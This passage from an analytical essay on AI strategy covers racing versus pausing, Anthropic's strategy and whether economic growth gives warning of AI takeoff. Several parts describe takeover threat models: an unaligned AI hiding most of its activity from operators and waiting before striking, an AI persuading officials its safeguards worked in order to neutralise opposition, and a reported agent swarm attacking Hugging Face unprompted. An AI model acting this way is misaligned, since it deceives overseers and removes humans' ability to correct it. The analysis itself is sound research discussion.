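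People who think that careful companies would probably fail anyway should therefore care less about protecting Plan C. Mowshowitz isn't sure they would fail, but agrees that a global pause may not happen and considers this Alexander's strongest point. Mowshowitz mainly objects to the trade-off itself, arguing that most of the disputed actions help both plans, though not equally. If resignations also raised *s*<sub>C</sub>, perhaps by making the remaining managers more cautious, they would have no downside in the formula. Extreme forms of SURA may harm Plan C, but Mowshowitz expects reasonable ones to help it on balance.

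Mowshowitz also points out that the right mix of efforts for the world needn't be the right mix for each person. A few people can prepare for a treaty's failure while others campaign for one. This division of labour fails if the campaigners need the people preparing Plan C to stop. Campaigners who consider building superintelligence morally forbidden do need them to stop.

### How much a lead can buy

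A company can spend a lead only if it has one. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long.

AI could do some of the safety research during the pause, so a month might yield more than a month's worth of research. But if aligning a superintelligence needs five more years of work at today's speed, AI would have to make that work 60 times faster to finish in a month. The speedup would have to cover any experiments that must run one after another and any results that people need to understand before they trust them. Even after considering the companies' hopes for automated safety research, Lifland calls their plans "nebulous" and doesn't expect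 them to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two.

Using the whole lead would also be difficult. To release its AI at the last possible moment, a company has to know how close its competitors are. If it believes they are four weeks behind, but could be wrong by three weeks in either direction, it can safely spend only one week. A company that overestimates its lead may lose the race while it is still testing, and one that underestimates it will release an AI it could have made safer.

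A pact among the leading companies would help with both problems. If the three leaders paused together, the time available would depend on their lead over the fourth company, and none of the three would have to guess what the other two were doing. Alexander therefore has good reason to rank such a pact above a race between them. But the fourth company may be Chinese, in which case the pause could last only as long as the American lead, which Lifland considers too short.

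### Two accounts of Anthropic's strategy

Critics of spending a lead often have Anthropic in mind. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to spend its lead on alignment research, and then complete the intelligence explosion "to gamble on a pivotal act". An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's abilities as AI systems build better ones. If so, Anthropic's plan is a version of the one Critch warned laboratories against in 2022.

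CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but begins by defending it. Making humanity permanently safe from extinction is very hard, and few people have laid out a complete plan for it. If the risk of misalignment were negligible, the strategy might even be the best available. According to CA23, commercial success has also given Anthropic political influence, and the company has probably made its competitors somewhat safer.

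In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the strategy differently, as a "race to the top" in which Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success, so that other companies copy them. Amodei says this doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

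Amodei's account needs no pivotal act, because better behaviour across the industry would keep the world safe, together with laws and AI systems that defend against dangerous ones. It does face the problem of overlap, because recruits can influence companies that compete for them, but a developer that hires from a different pool, or doesn't care what its recruits think, may carry on as before. Laws would have to restrain such developers at home, and Amodei relies on export controls and diplomacy for those in China.

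The two accounts agree about much of what Anthropic does now. Amodei admits the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one to superintelligence and one to higher safety standards. That would be a good trade only if the standards were high enough, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". Amodei also says the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is behind, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to insist on leading.

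CA23's charge is plausible as a prediction of what a leading company would be tempted to do. A company that had raced into the lead and believed a less careful competitor was weeks behind would have strong reasons to use its AI to stop that competitor, whatever it had intended earlier. But the charge is an inference from behaviour, and a company that only wanted to influence the industry by leading it would behave much the same until its AI was strong enough for a pivotal act, so outsiders might not find out which account was right until it was too late to object.

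In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), written under the name So8res, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares makes a criticism that doesn't depend on knowing Anthropic's intentions. Soares is unsure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely. But he argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building it has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary.

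### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei does want to change some of those circumstances. In the September essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet.

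Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thought that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little use for a pause in 2023, but researchers now have models capable enough to learn from.

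In a second essay, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. The limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

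Lifland estimates how much time these measures would gain. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days because research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

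These are median estimates with wide ranges, but they would have to be too low by a large factor for the measures to gain even the one year that Amodei hopes for. Lifland welcomes the waiting period as practice and would make it longer. None of the measures would end the acute risk period on its own, but they could help end it, especially if evaluators found problems that persuaded governments to do more.

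For that to happen, somebody has to be able to act on what the evaluators find. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf doesn't think the industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's concern about AI was not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei's second essay partly answers this by proposing that the government be able to block both a model's release and its use inside the company. Lifland supports that power despite expecting many disputes about risk, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own projects in the public's interest.

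### Whether developers would pause together

Plan C requires companies to compete as hard as they can and then cooperate at the most dangerous moment. Buterin thinks the competition undermines the cooperation. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he applies a principle from Alexander's earlier writing that people should use methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Logical debate meets this standard because good arguments are easier to make for true claims, but racing doesn't, because a reckless company can use a fast data centre just as effectively as a careful one.

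Buterin also thinks that most conflicts are between people who all have some reason to believe they are right. If every developer thinks it is the careful one, each will want to widen its lead, and none will see why it should be the one to wait. From outside, a company that accelerates to make AI safe looks much like one that accelerates to dominate. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. It is unclear how often that would happen, because they share some worries that ordinary competitors don't, and they might become more willing to stop as the danger became obvious.

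In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving proposes a unilateral pause that is meant to make stopping easier for the first company. The company stops work on making its AI more capable and moves the people who did it to alignment and products. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. If the pause doesn't cause others to pause, the company starts training again. Irving argues that Alexander attacked a weaker version, in which the company stops for good and dismisses its staff.

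Even a conditional pause could be damaging for a company relying on Plan C. If it has a one-month lead, pauses for three months and nobody follows, it resumes two months behind. A company that only wants to influence the industry loses much less, since it can keep selling its products and, by Amodei's account, can still set an example from second place. So Anthropic's willingness to try a conditional pause would be some evidence about which of the two accounts of its strategy is right.

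A company could also promise to pause only if others do, but Irving doubts that this would be easier than stopping first. To keep such a promise, managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence, which companies don't usually act on, whether competitors had really stopped and what they would do next. Embedded evaluators could make the evidence clearer by confirming that each company had stopped its training runs. But they would have to be inside every company that mattered, including the Chinese ones, and getting them there would take much of the international agreement that Plan C is supposed to do without.

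## The case for judging takeoff by economic growth

Every plan for stopping the race or using a lead needs time, and most also need people outside the AI companies to notice what is happening. Christiano's growth definition is an attempt to describe, in terms anyone could check, whether those conditions will be met. A slow takeoff requires a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it does. Christiano expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

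When AI Impacts applied the definition, it required the longer doubling to end before the shorter one began. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow. For example, if output stayed flat for three years and doubled in the fourth, it would also have doubled within four years.

### Why output might speed up first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one will already transform the world, making growth almost as fast and armies almost as powerful as the better one would. He expected to see AI that could produce 50% growth before AI that could produce 100%, probably with years between them. He also thought growth was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones. If he is right, AI will have radically changed the world before people make decisions about the most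 dangerous systems.

The first premise is that a worse version of a technology usually comes first, because it is easier to build and a company that can sell it has no reason to wait. Before an AI can run a whole factory, an earlier one can presumably plan its deliveries, and the owner would pay for that. Christiano thinks this kind of reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

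Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepts that every invention has forerunners, but denies that their effects are proportionate. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. He also asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

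Much of the argument is about chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours but who have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano considers this comparison the best argument for fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will be trying to make each AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replies that relatively few genes separate humans from chimpanzees, so some small design changes must add many abilities at once. Developers might find such a change before weaker systems have had time to double the economy.

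Christiano's answer shows that AI need not repeat the chimpanzee case, but it doesn't show that AI won't. His argument is also stronger for abilities that customers pay for than for others. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would wait, while one that could hide everything would strike. Customers pay for neither ability, so economic output might look the same in both cases.

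In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, though he thought Christiano's wording failed to convey his own view. So the definition at least lets them disagree about something other people could observe.

### Growth and transformative AI

Cotra's 20–30% standard for transformative AI grew out of a looser definition by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a more detailed version, AI qualifies if it fits any of three descriptions: it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition; it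 could do, at a similar cost, the jobs that accounted for most of the world's full-time employment or wages in 2016; or it could drive the transition itself, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons. Only the second is directly economic. If a government used AI to set up permanent total surveillance, that might well count as transformative even if output stagnated.

Cotra quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution, during which growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. Another tenfold acceleration, starting from 2–3%, would bring growth to 20–30% a year. At 20%, output doubles in 3.8 years, so AI that met Cotra's standard could bring about the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition. But Cotra's standard is based on what growth would be if people used the AI everywhere it was profitable, so AI could be transformative for some time before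 growth accelerated if firms were slow to adopt it or governments restricted it. According to Open Philanthropy, Cotra's draft report put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also defines explosive growth as 30% a year, measured against the highest output of any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. If a war cut world output by 60%, rebuilding could double it without AI, and Christiano's wording doesn't exclude such a doubling. The paper puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It warns against confidence in this estimate because it applies economic models to conditions in which no one has seen them work.

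Growth rates also let readers compare very different forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes one scenario in which AI adds about 0.12 percentage points to yearly growth for ten years, and another in which growth climbs steadily from 2% to 18% by 2045. Growth in the second scenario is much faster than most economists expect, but it doesn't include a four-year doubling, because even four years at 18% would only multiply output by 1.94.

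### Twelve thousand years of output

Growth of 20% or 30% a year looks less fanciful against the long history of the world economy than against the past century, when growth was around 3%. David Roodman, writing for Coefficient Giving, studied estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, when about four million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each. Growth has tended to speed up as the economy has become larger. One explanation is that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate, and innovations make it larger still.

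If growth keeps speeding up in this way, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next ones take 10, 5 and 2.5, and any number of them fit into 40 years. A simple formula with this property is

*Y* = *C* / (*t*\* − *t*),

where *Y* is output, *C* is a constant and *t*\* is the date at which output becomes infinite. Output doubles between eight and four years before that date, and again between two years and one year before it. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, with two years between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the first one-year doubling.

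Roodman's model is more flexible because it includes random shocks and estimates from the data how strongly growth depends on output. Starting from 2019, it gives 2047 as the median year for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is one in 10<sup>69</sup>. Since infinite output is impossible, Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might explode or collapse.

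Such extrapolations have failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and half-jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman's model also fits some periods badly. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than predicted.

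Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, again finds a median of 2047. Roodman contrasts this with a reasonable forecast based on present conditions, in which growth settles at 2.5% or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. He concludes that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

The extrapolation weakens the objection that very fast growth is unthinkable, but it can't show that AI will cause a growth explosion, because it isn't based on anything about AI. For most of history, more output meant more people, and so more potential inventors, but in most of the world people now have fewer children as they get richer. AI might restore the link between output and inventors if money could buy AI researchers.

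Roodman's work leaves open whether growth would pass through the intermediate speeds. AI Impacts looked for times when it hadn't. Using estimates of world output listed on Wikipedia, most of them from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, it searched for cases in which output doubled in *n* years without having already doubled in 4*n* years or less. It found two:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
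- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000.

The older case is less certain. Towards the end of the preceding period, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. A doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken 45,000 years at that pace. The acceleration seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, in about 9000 BC.

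Christiano had meant to set his threshold for fast takeoff above anything in history. He accepted that he had been wrong, though he suspected that better data would make the early jumps look more gradual. The industrial revolution isn't on the list, which gives some support to his view that economies accelerate by stages. But people who expect AI to resemble the arrival of farming can cite it as a precedent for skipping a stage. Both cases come from periods for which output is estimated mostly from population, so they are weak evidence for either side. Daniel Kokotajlo, the search's corresponding author, later argued that growth is overrated as a measure of takeoff, partly because it may accelerate too late to serve as a warning.

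### The factor of three

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that gradual progress in AI might not produce a slow takeoff in the growth figures. AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to matter, and then quickly outgrow the rest of it. Christiano replied with a simple model of when this would happen.

Suppose that people produce 1 unit of output a year, and that this never changes. AI produces *A*, which multiplies by *k* every year. AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is 1 + *A*. The first one-year doubling begins when

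1 + *kA* = 2(1 + *A*), or *A* = 1 / (*k* − 2).

If *k* is 2 or less, total output never doubles in a year, because the human part isn't growing. If *k* is larger, takeoff is slow only if output at least doubled over the previous four years. AI output was *A*/*k*<sup>4</sup> at the start of those years, so the condition is

1 + *A* ≥ 2(1 + *A*/*k*<sup>4</sup>).

Substituting 1/(*k* − 2) for *A* gives *k* + 2/*k*<sup>4</sup> ≤ 3, which holds for *k* up to about 2.97. Christiano also allows for ordinary growth in human output. If that is 3% a year, the limit rises to about 3.2.

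| Years from the start of the first one-year doubling | Output if *k* = 2.5 | Output if *k* = 3 | Output if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1.80 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.25 |

With *k* at 2.5, AI already produces twice as much as people when the one-year doubling begins. Output has nearly tripled over the previous four years, so takeoff is slow. With *k* at 10, AI produces only an eighth as much as people at that point, and output has risen by about 12% over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast.

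The model also shows how little time a slow takeoff can leave. With *k* at 2.5, the first four-year doubling ends only about eight months before the one-year doubling begins. A government wouldn't have to wait for the four-year doubling to end, since growth would already be 17%, 36% and 67% in the three years before the one-year doubling. With *k* at 10, growth in those years would be 0.1%, 1% and 11%, so only the last would stand out from an ordinary boom.

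When he replied, Christiano thought AI's output was growing more than threefold a year, which would imply a fast takeoff if nothing else mattered. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of that was for cases close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10% to much more abrupt ones. People would get nearly the same warning from a takeoff with *k* at 2.9, which counts as slow, as from one with *k* at 3.1, which counts as fast. Christiano had therefore moved further from Yudkowsky's view, even though his odds of a fast takeoff had risen to nearly even.

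Several things could make AI grow more slowly than in the model. Developers need new computers as well as more researchers, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of discoveries, partly because researchers get in each other's way. Investment also can't keep rising at its current rate for long. But companies may use a large share of their AI systems for AI research. Progress could then speed up once AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions.

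Christiano thinks the biggest question is how much revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the likelihood of a slow takeoff depends heavily on how accountants value speculative investments in AI.

### When AI and people work together

A perfect substitute adds to what people produce without making them more productive. But AI and human work can also be complements, so that together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. A programmer who uses AI is an example. Christiano thinks that even a modest amount of this would slow takeoff considerably. To see why, replace total output in the model with

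*Y* = (1 + √*A*)<sup>2</sup> = 1 + *A* + 2√*A*,

where the last term is the gain from working together. This is only one of many possible formulas. An AI sector that could produce just 1% as much as people on its own now raises total output by 21%, so its effects appear much earlier. Later, when AI is abundant, the shortage of human work holds growth back for a time. The limit on *k* for a slow takeoff rises from about 3 to about 5.6. If AI output grows fivefold a year, takeoff is fast when AI is a substitute and slow when it is a complement.

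AI might do short tasks well while people are still needed for projects that take months. Christiano gives perhaps a 30% chance that this one source of complementarity between AI and people would be enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow.

A commenter on the same post expects complementarity to be low enough to ignore. The commenter cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly, the job still takes a tenth as long as before. A firm that removes the last human step can go much faster, so firms may not keep people in the process for long. The commenter would consider slow takeoff likely if persuaded that this was wrong.

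Very strong complementarity between people and AI could even make takeoff more abrupt. If people are essential for one step in everything the economy produces, output can't grow much while AI learns the other steps. Once AI learns the last step, output might jump. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on people being helpful to AI but not indispensable.

### Measuring tasks instead of output

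In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He wanted a measure of takeoff that didn't depend on how quickly firms put AI to use. He also considered using the time GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. That would be easy to measure, but bottlenecks might keep GDP from reflecting explosive growth in AI's abilities.

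Cognitive tasks include any work that someone could do remotely or that takes place in the brain, such as the thinking part of a plumber's job. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

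Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. About half of the world's roughly $100 trillion yearly output goes to labour, so automating a fifth of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson thinks that by the end point, AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

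He estimates the time in two steps, as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" developers need to train the second AI than the first. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess is that the second AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, but he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. If developers increase effective compute about threefold each year, they need eight years to reach 10,000 times. Accounting for bottlenecks raises the estimate to 12 years, and including AI's contribution to research and the economy lowers it to about five.

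Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median takeoff time was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. His personal estimate had the same median but a wider range. The model assumes that AI improves continuously as researchers put in more effort, so its results are not independent evidence against a sudden jump. It also leaves out delays between building an AI and using it.

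On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra has since called world output an important yardstick but given more attention to progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI automated all their intellectual work in 2028. In a fast takeoff, physical technology changes little while AI is improving itself, and then centuries of progress arrive within months or even days. In a slow takeoff, AI has to automate the physical production of chips and other equipment before it can improve itself so quickly. People therefore see changes earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years.

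Both measures track AI's capabilities more closely than GDP does, but they are harder to observe. Davidson acknowledges that it would be difficult to determine what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform, and that the economy keeps creating new tasks. Output figures are public, so people who disagree about AI can agree in advance on what result would settle their disagreement. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question based on Christiano's definition.

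Output is also a broader measure than a test of AI, which covers only the abilities its designers thought of. Output includes anything that people pay for, so if AI turned out to be unexpectedly good at designing drugs or organising freight, the gains could show up in the total even if nobody had predicted them.

Finally, growth on this scale would be hard to fake. A company can train a model on questions like those in a test, but it can't double world output without customers, electricity and equipment that others would notice. Governments can exaggerate their own growth, but one country's exaggeration has a limited effect on world growth, which is a weighted average.

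## Whether the point of no return comes before growth accelerates

Growth figures are public and hard to fake, but they are useful as a warning only if growth accelerates while people can still act. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that it may well accelerate too late.

Kokotajlo cares most about the point of no return, the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects it to come before an unaligned AI is building swarms of tiny robots, perhaps when developers deploy that AI or finish training it, or even years earlier if weaker systems have already sent events off course. People would probably lose influence gradually rather than on a single day, and the economy could look quite ordinary while they did.

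He defines faster growth as a rate noticeably above the usual one, say 9% a year or more. He thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before growth reaches that rate, though he admits it could come at the same time or years later.

### Two effects with separate delays

Kokotajlo's argument has four steps:

1. Something has to make growth speed up. Space mining, fusion power and 3D printing probably won't do it within 20 years, so if growth speeds up soon, AI will almost certainly be the cause.
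2. Growth will then come some time after the AI abilities that make it possible, because firms need time to put them to use.
3. A point of no return brought about by AI would also follow from AI abilities, but perhaps from different ones and after a different delay.
4. Anyone who expects the two to come close together therefore has to show that both sets of abilities will arrive at about the same time, and that the delays will be similar.

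Suppose the abilities that speed up growth arrive in year *G* and take *g* years to affect it, while the dangerous abilities arrive in year *D* and take *d* years to bring about the point of no return. Faster growth then gives a warning of

*W* = (*D* + *d*) − (*G* + *g*)

years. If *W* is negative, the warning comes too late. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Growth speeds up | Point of no return | Warning |
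|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI slowly | Year 2 + 5 = 7 | Year 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 years too late |
| Firms adopt AI quickly | Year 2 + 1 = 3 | Year 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 years |
| Dangerous abilities come first | Year 4 + 1 = 5 | Year 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 years too late |
| Both effects are slow | Year 2 + 5 = 7 | Year 4 + 6 = 10 | 3 years |

In the top row, AI is able to transform the economy two years before it can do anything dangerous, but the warning still comes too late. A treaty that took five years to negotiate would come too late in every row if governments waited for faster growth before starting.

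Kokotajlo says that uncertainty supports his view, and it does weaken the claim that the two events will coincide. But Christiano's argument only requires growth to accelerate first. Not knowing the four numbers is a good reason not to rely on growth as the only warning, but not a reason to expect that warning to fail.

The same reasoning counts against using past growth to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Kokotajlo compares this to extrapolating the world's temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. He admires Roodman's model and calculates that it implies a median date of about 2037 for transformative AI, but he doesn't think anyone should forecast AI this way. He also rejects the argument that transformative AI must be at least five years away because AI would otherwise already be raising growth.

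He adds what he calls a sketch of two possibilities. If the strategically important skills arrive together, AI goes from doing nothing important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. Growth then speeds up shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning. If the skills arrive separately, those that drive growth could come before or after the dangerous ones, so growth is an unreliable warning sign.

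The first half of the dilemma depends on how long AI spends doing everything badly and expensively. Christiano expects this stage to last years and be very profitable, so growth could speed up during it even though AI gained its skills together. The second half is stronger, but an unreliable sign can still be informative if it usually comes first.

### Losing control in an ordinary economy

Kokotajlo describes several ways the point of no return could come before growth accelerates. In one, AI takes over politically or militarily before it has had much effect on the economy. This could happen because the skills needed for a takeover may be easier to develop than those needed to transform the economy, and because new AI abilities tend to be very expensive at first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could still be worth it as the power behind a political faction, but to pay for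 itself by replacing workers who cost $200 a day, it would have to do the work of 5,000 of them.

Speeding up the world economy may also take longer than seizing power. Firms have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established companies. Cortés, by contrast, conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo accepts that many wars take longer, but his argument requires only that some takeovers be quicker than an economic transformation.

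An unaligned AI might only need to neutralise its opposition, without taking over anything, because it can wait if nobody is going to stop it. When he wrote, the opposition consisted of "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. The AI would just have to persuade powerful people that its safety measures had worked and that those who wanted more were paranoid. Plenty of respected humans would probably be saying so already. People could bring about the same result with weaker AI, for example if a company that dismissed the risk used its systems to win the argument.

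This scenario has become somewhat harder to bring about since 2020, because the opposition now includes people as prominent as Amodei. But opponents can lose without anyone silencing them, if they can't agree on what to do or if officials decide the existing safeguards are good enough.

In another scenario, rival superpowers hoard their best AI, as in a cold war. The technology could speed up growth, but it doesn't because most of it is not for sale. Kokotajlo also suggests that AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer solve the problem. Or research tools might improve so quickly that a later invention brings about the point of no return before an earlier one has raised growth.

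With many scenarios, at least one is more likely to happen, but there are also many ways for AI to be economically useful, probably more than there are for it to cause a disaster. Kokotajlo considers this objection and replies that a few useful applications wouldn't speed up world growth. He thinks AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks to do that, perhaps 30%, and finds it plausible that these would include enough to make a point of no return possible.

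A rough calculation supports him if automation is gradual, because AI could then take over a great deal of work without a dramatic change in the growth rate. On the figures Davidson used, AI that did 30% of the world's work would free people to produce other things worth about 15% of world output, assuming they found equally productive jobs. Spread over ten years, this would add about 1.4 percentage points to yearly growth, which would be a boom but would leave growth well short of 9%. Spread over two years, it would add about seven points a year, which everyone would notice.

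### Regulation and the conditions for a doubling

Kokotajlo later added a possibility from Yudkowsky to the LessWrong version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that regulation will keep AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the rules.

Yudkowsky's main example was vaccines. Researchers can already design one in a day and then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Cars that can drive themselves in 99% of situations might work well in a new city with no other cars, but nobody is building such cities. He imagined a company whose AI ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved the company's self-driving car. Another reason he expected growth to stay on trend was that world output is the sum of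 many products, and AI would have to speed up several stages of production together for most of them.

Christiano replied that he expects very fast growth to begin in factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and the other things that go into data centres, not in housing or health care. Some governments may refuse to allow this, but he thought it unlikely that they all would. Cotra added that much of the gain could come in areas such as chip design and freight, where there is less regulation and firms don't deal directly with the public.

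Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said that a rise of only 10% in world output would look to him like part of a takeoff if it came from a fourfold increase in the production of computing power, starting from 2.5% of the total. Figures for total output would show a strong boom, but not the much faster growth in computing behind it.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, AI's abilities could rise steadily for years while economic output stayed on trend, and anyone who tested the systems would see the improvement. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* points out that barriers to using AI are a reason to expect a slow takeoff with little economic effect, rather than an abrupt one.

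Christiano also disagrees with Kokotajlo about the delay. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the LessWrong version, Christiano still expects growth to speed up before the point of no return, because AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Firms could then deploy each system and speed up the economy with it in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This would make *g* small in the formula above. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind.

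Shorter cycles help with software, which can reach millions of users in a day. They help less where somebody has to build a factory or a power line first, and Christiano expects factories and power lines to be among the things that grow early. He also has limited confidence in the warning. During the debate he thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, but added that this "might be too late to be helpful".

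Rob Bensinger raised a different objection, in a summary of Yudkowsky's view that Yudkowsky confirmed. For output to double over four years before it first doubles in one, a lot of things have to go right:

- There has to be a year in which output doubles at all.
- It must be possible to build AI that can transform the economy before anyone builds AI that ends the world.
- The first kind of AI must not lead to superintelligence in under four years.
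- Nobody may reach superintelligence by another route in that time.
- Researchers have to choose to develop the economically useful kind first.
- Businesses have to find a wide variety of profitable uses for it.
- Regulators have to let them.

If each condition were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of a slow takeoff would be 21%. At 90% each, it would be 48%. But the conditions aren't independent, since an AI that could double world output would give companies a huge incentive to develop it, find uses for it and lobby for permission. Multiplying the probabilities therefore makes a slow takeoff look less likely than it is. An abrupt takeoff also depends on conditions, such as no earlier system being useful enough to transform the economy.

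Yudkowsky and Christiano ended up disagreeing widely about how likely a slow takeoff was. After reading Bensinger's list, another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would give it a 5% chance. Christiano still thought it was the more likely outcome, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Much of this gap comes from different views about when AGI will arrive. In a comment on the debate, Kokotajlo considered what would follow if it arrived in 2030. On Christiano's view, the economy should double between 2025 and 2028, and again in 2029. Kokotajlo saw no sign that this was about to happen. He thought Christiano and Cotra mostly took the absence of faster growth as evidence that AGI was further away, whereas he mostly took it as evidence that takeoff would be fast. Both sides would expect ordinary growth at first, so the growth figures can't show which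 of them is right. Other evidence that AGI is close, such as AI systems' test results, would favour Kokotajlo's reading.

### The world in 1700
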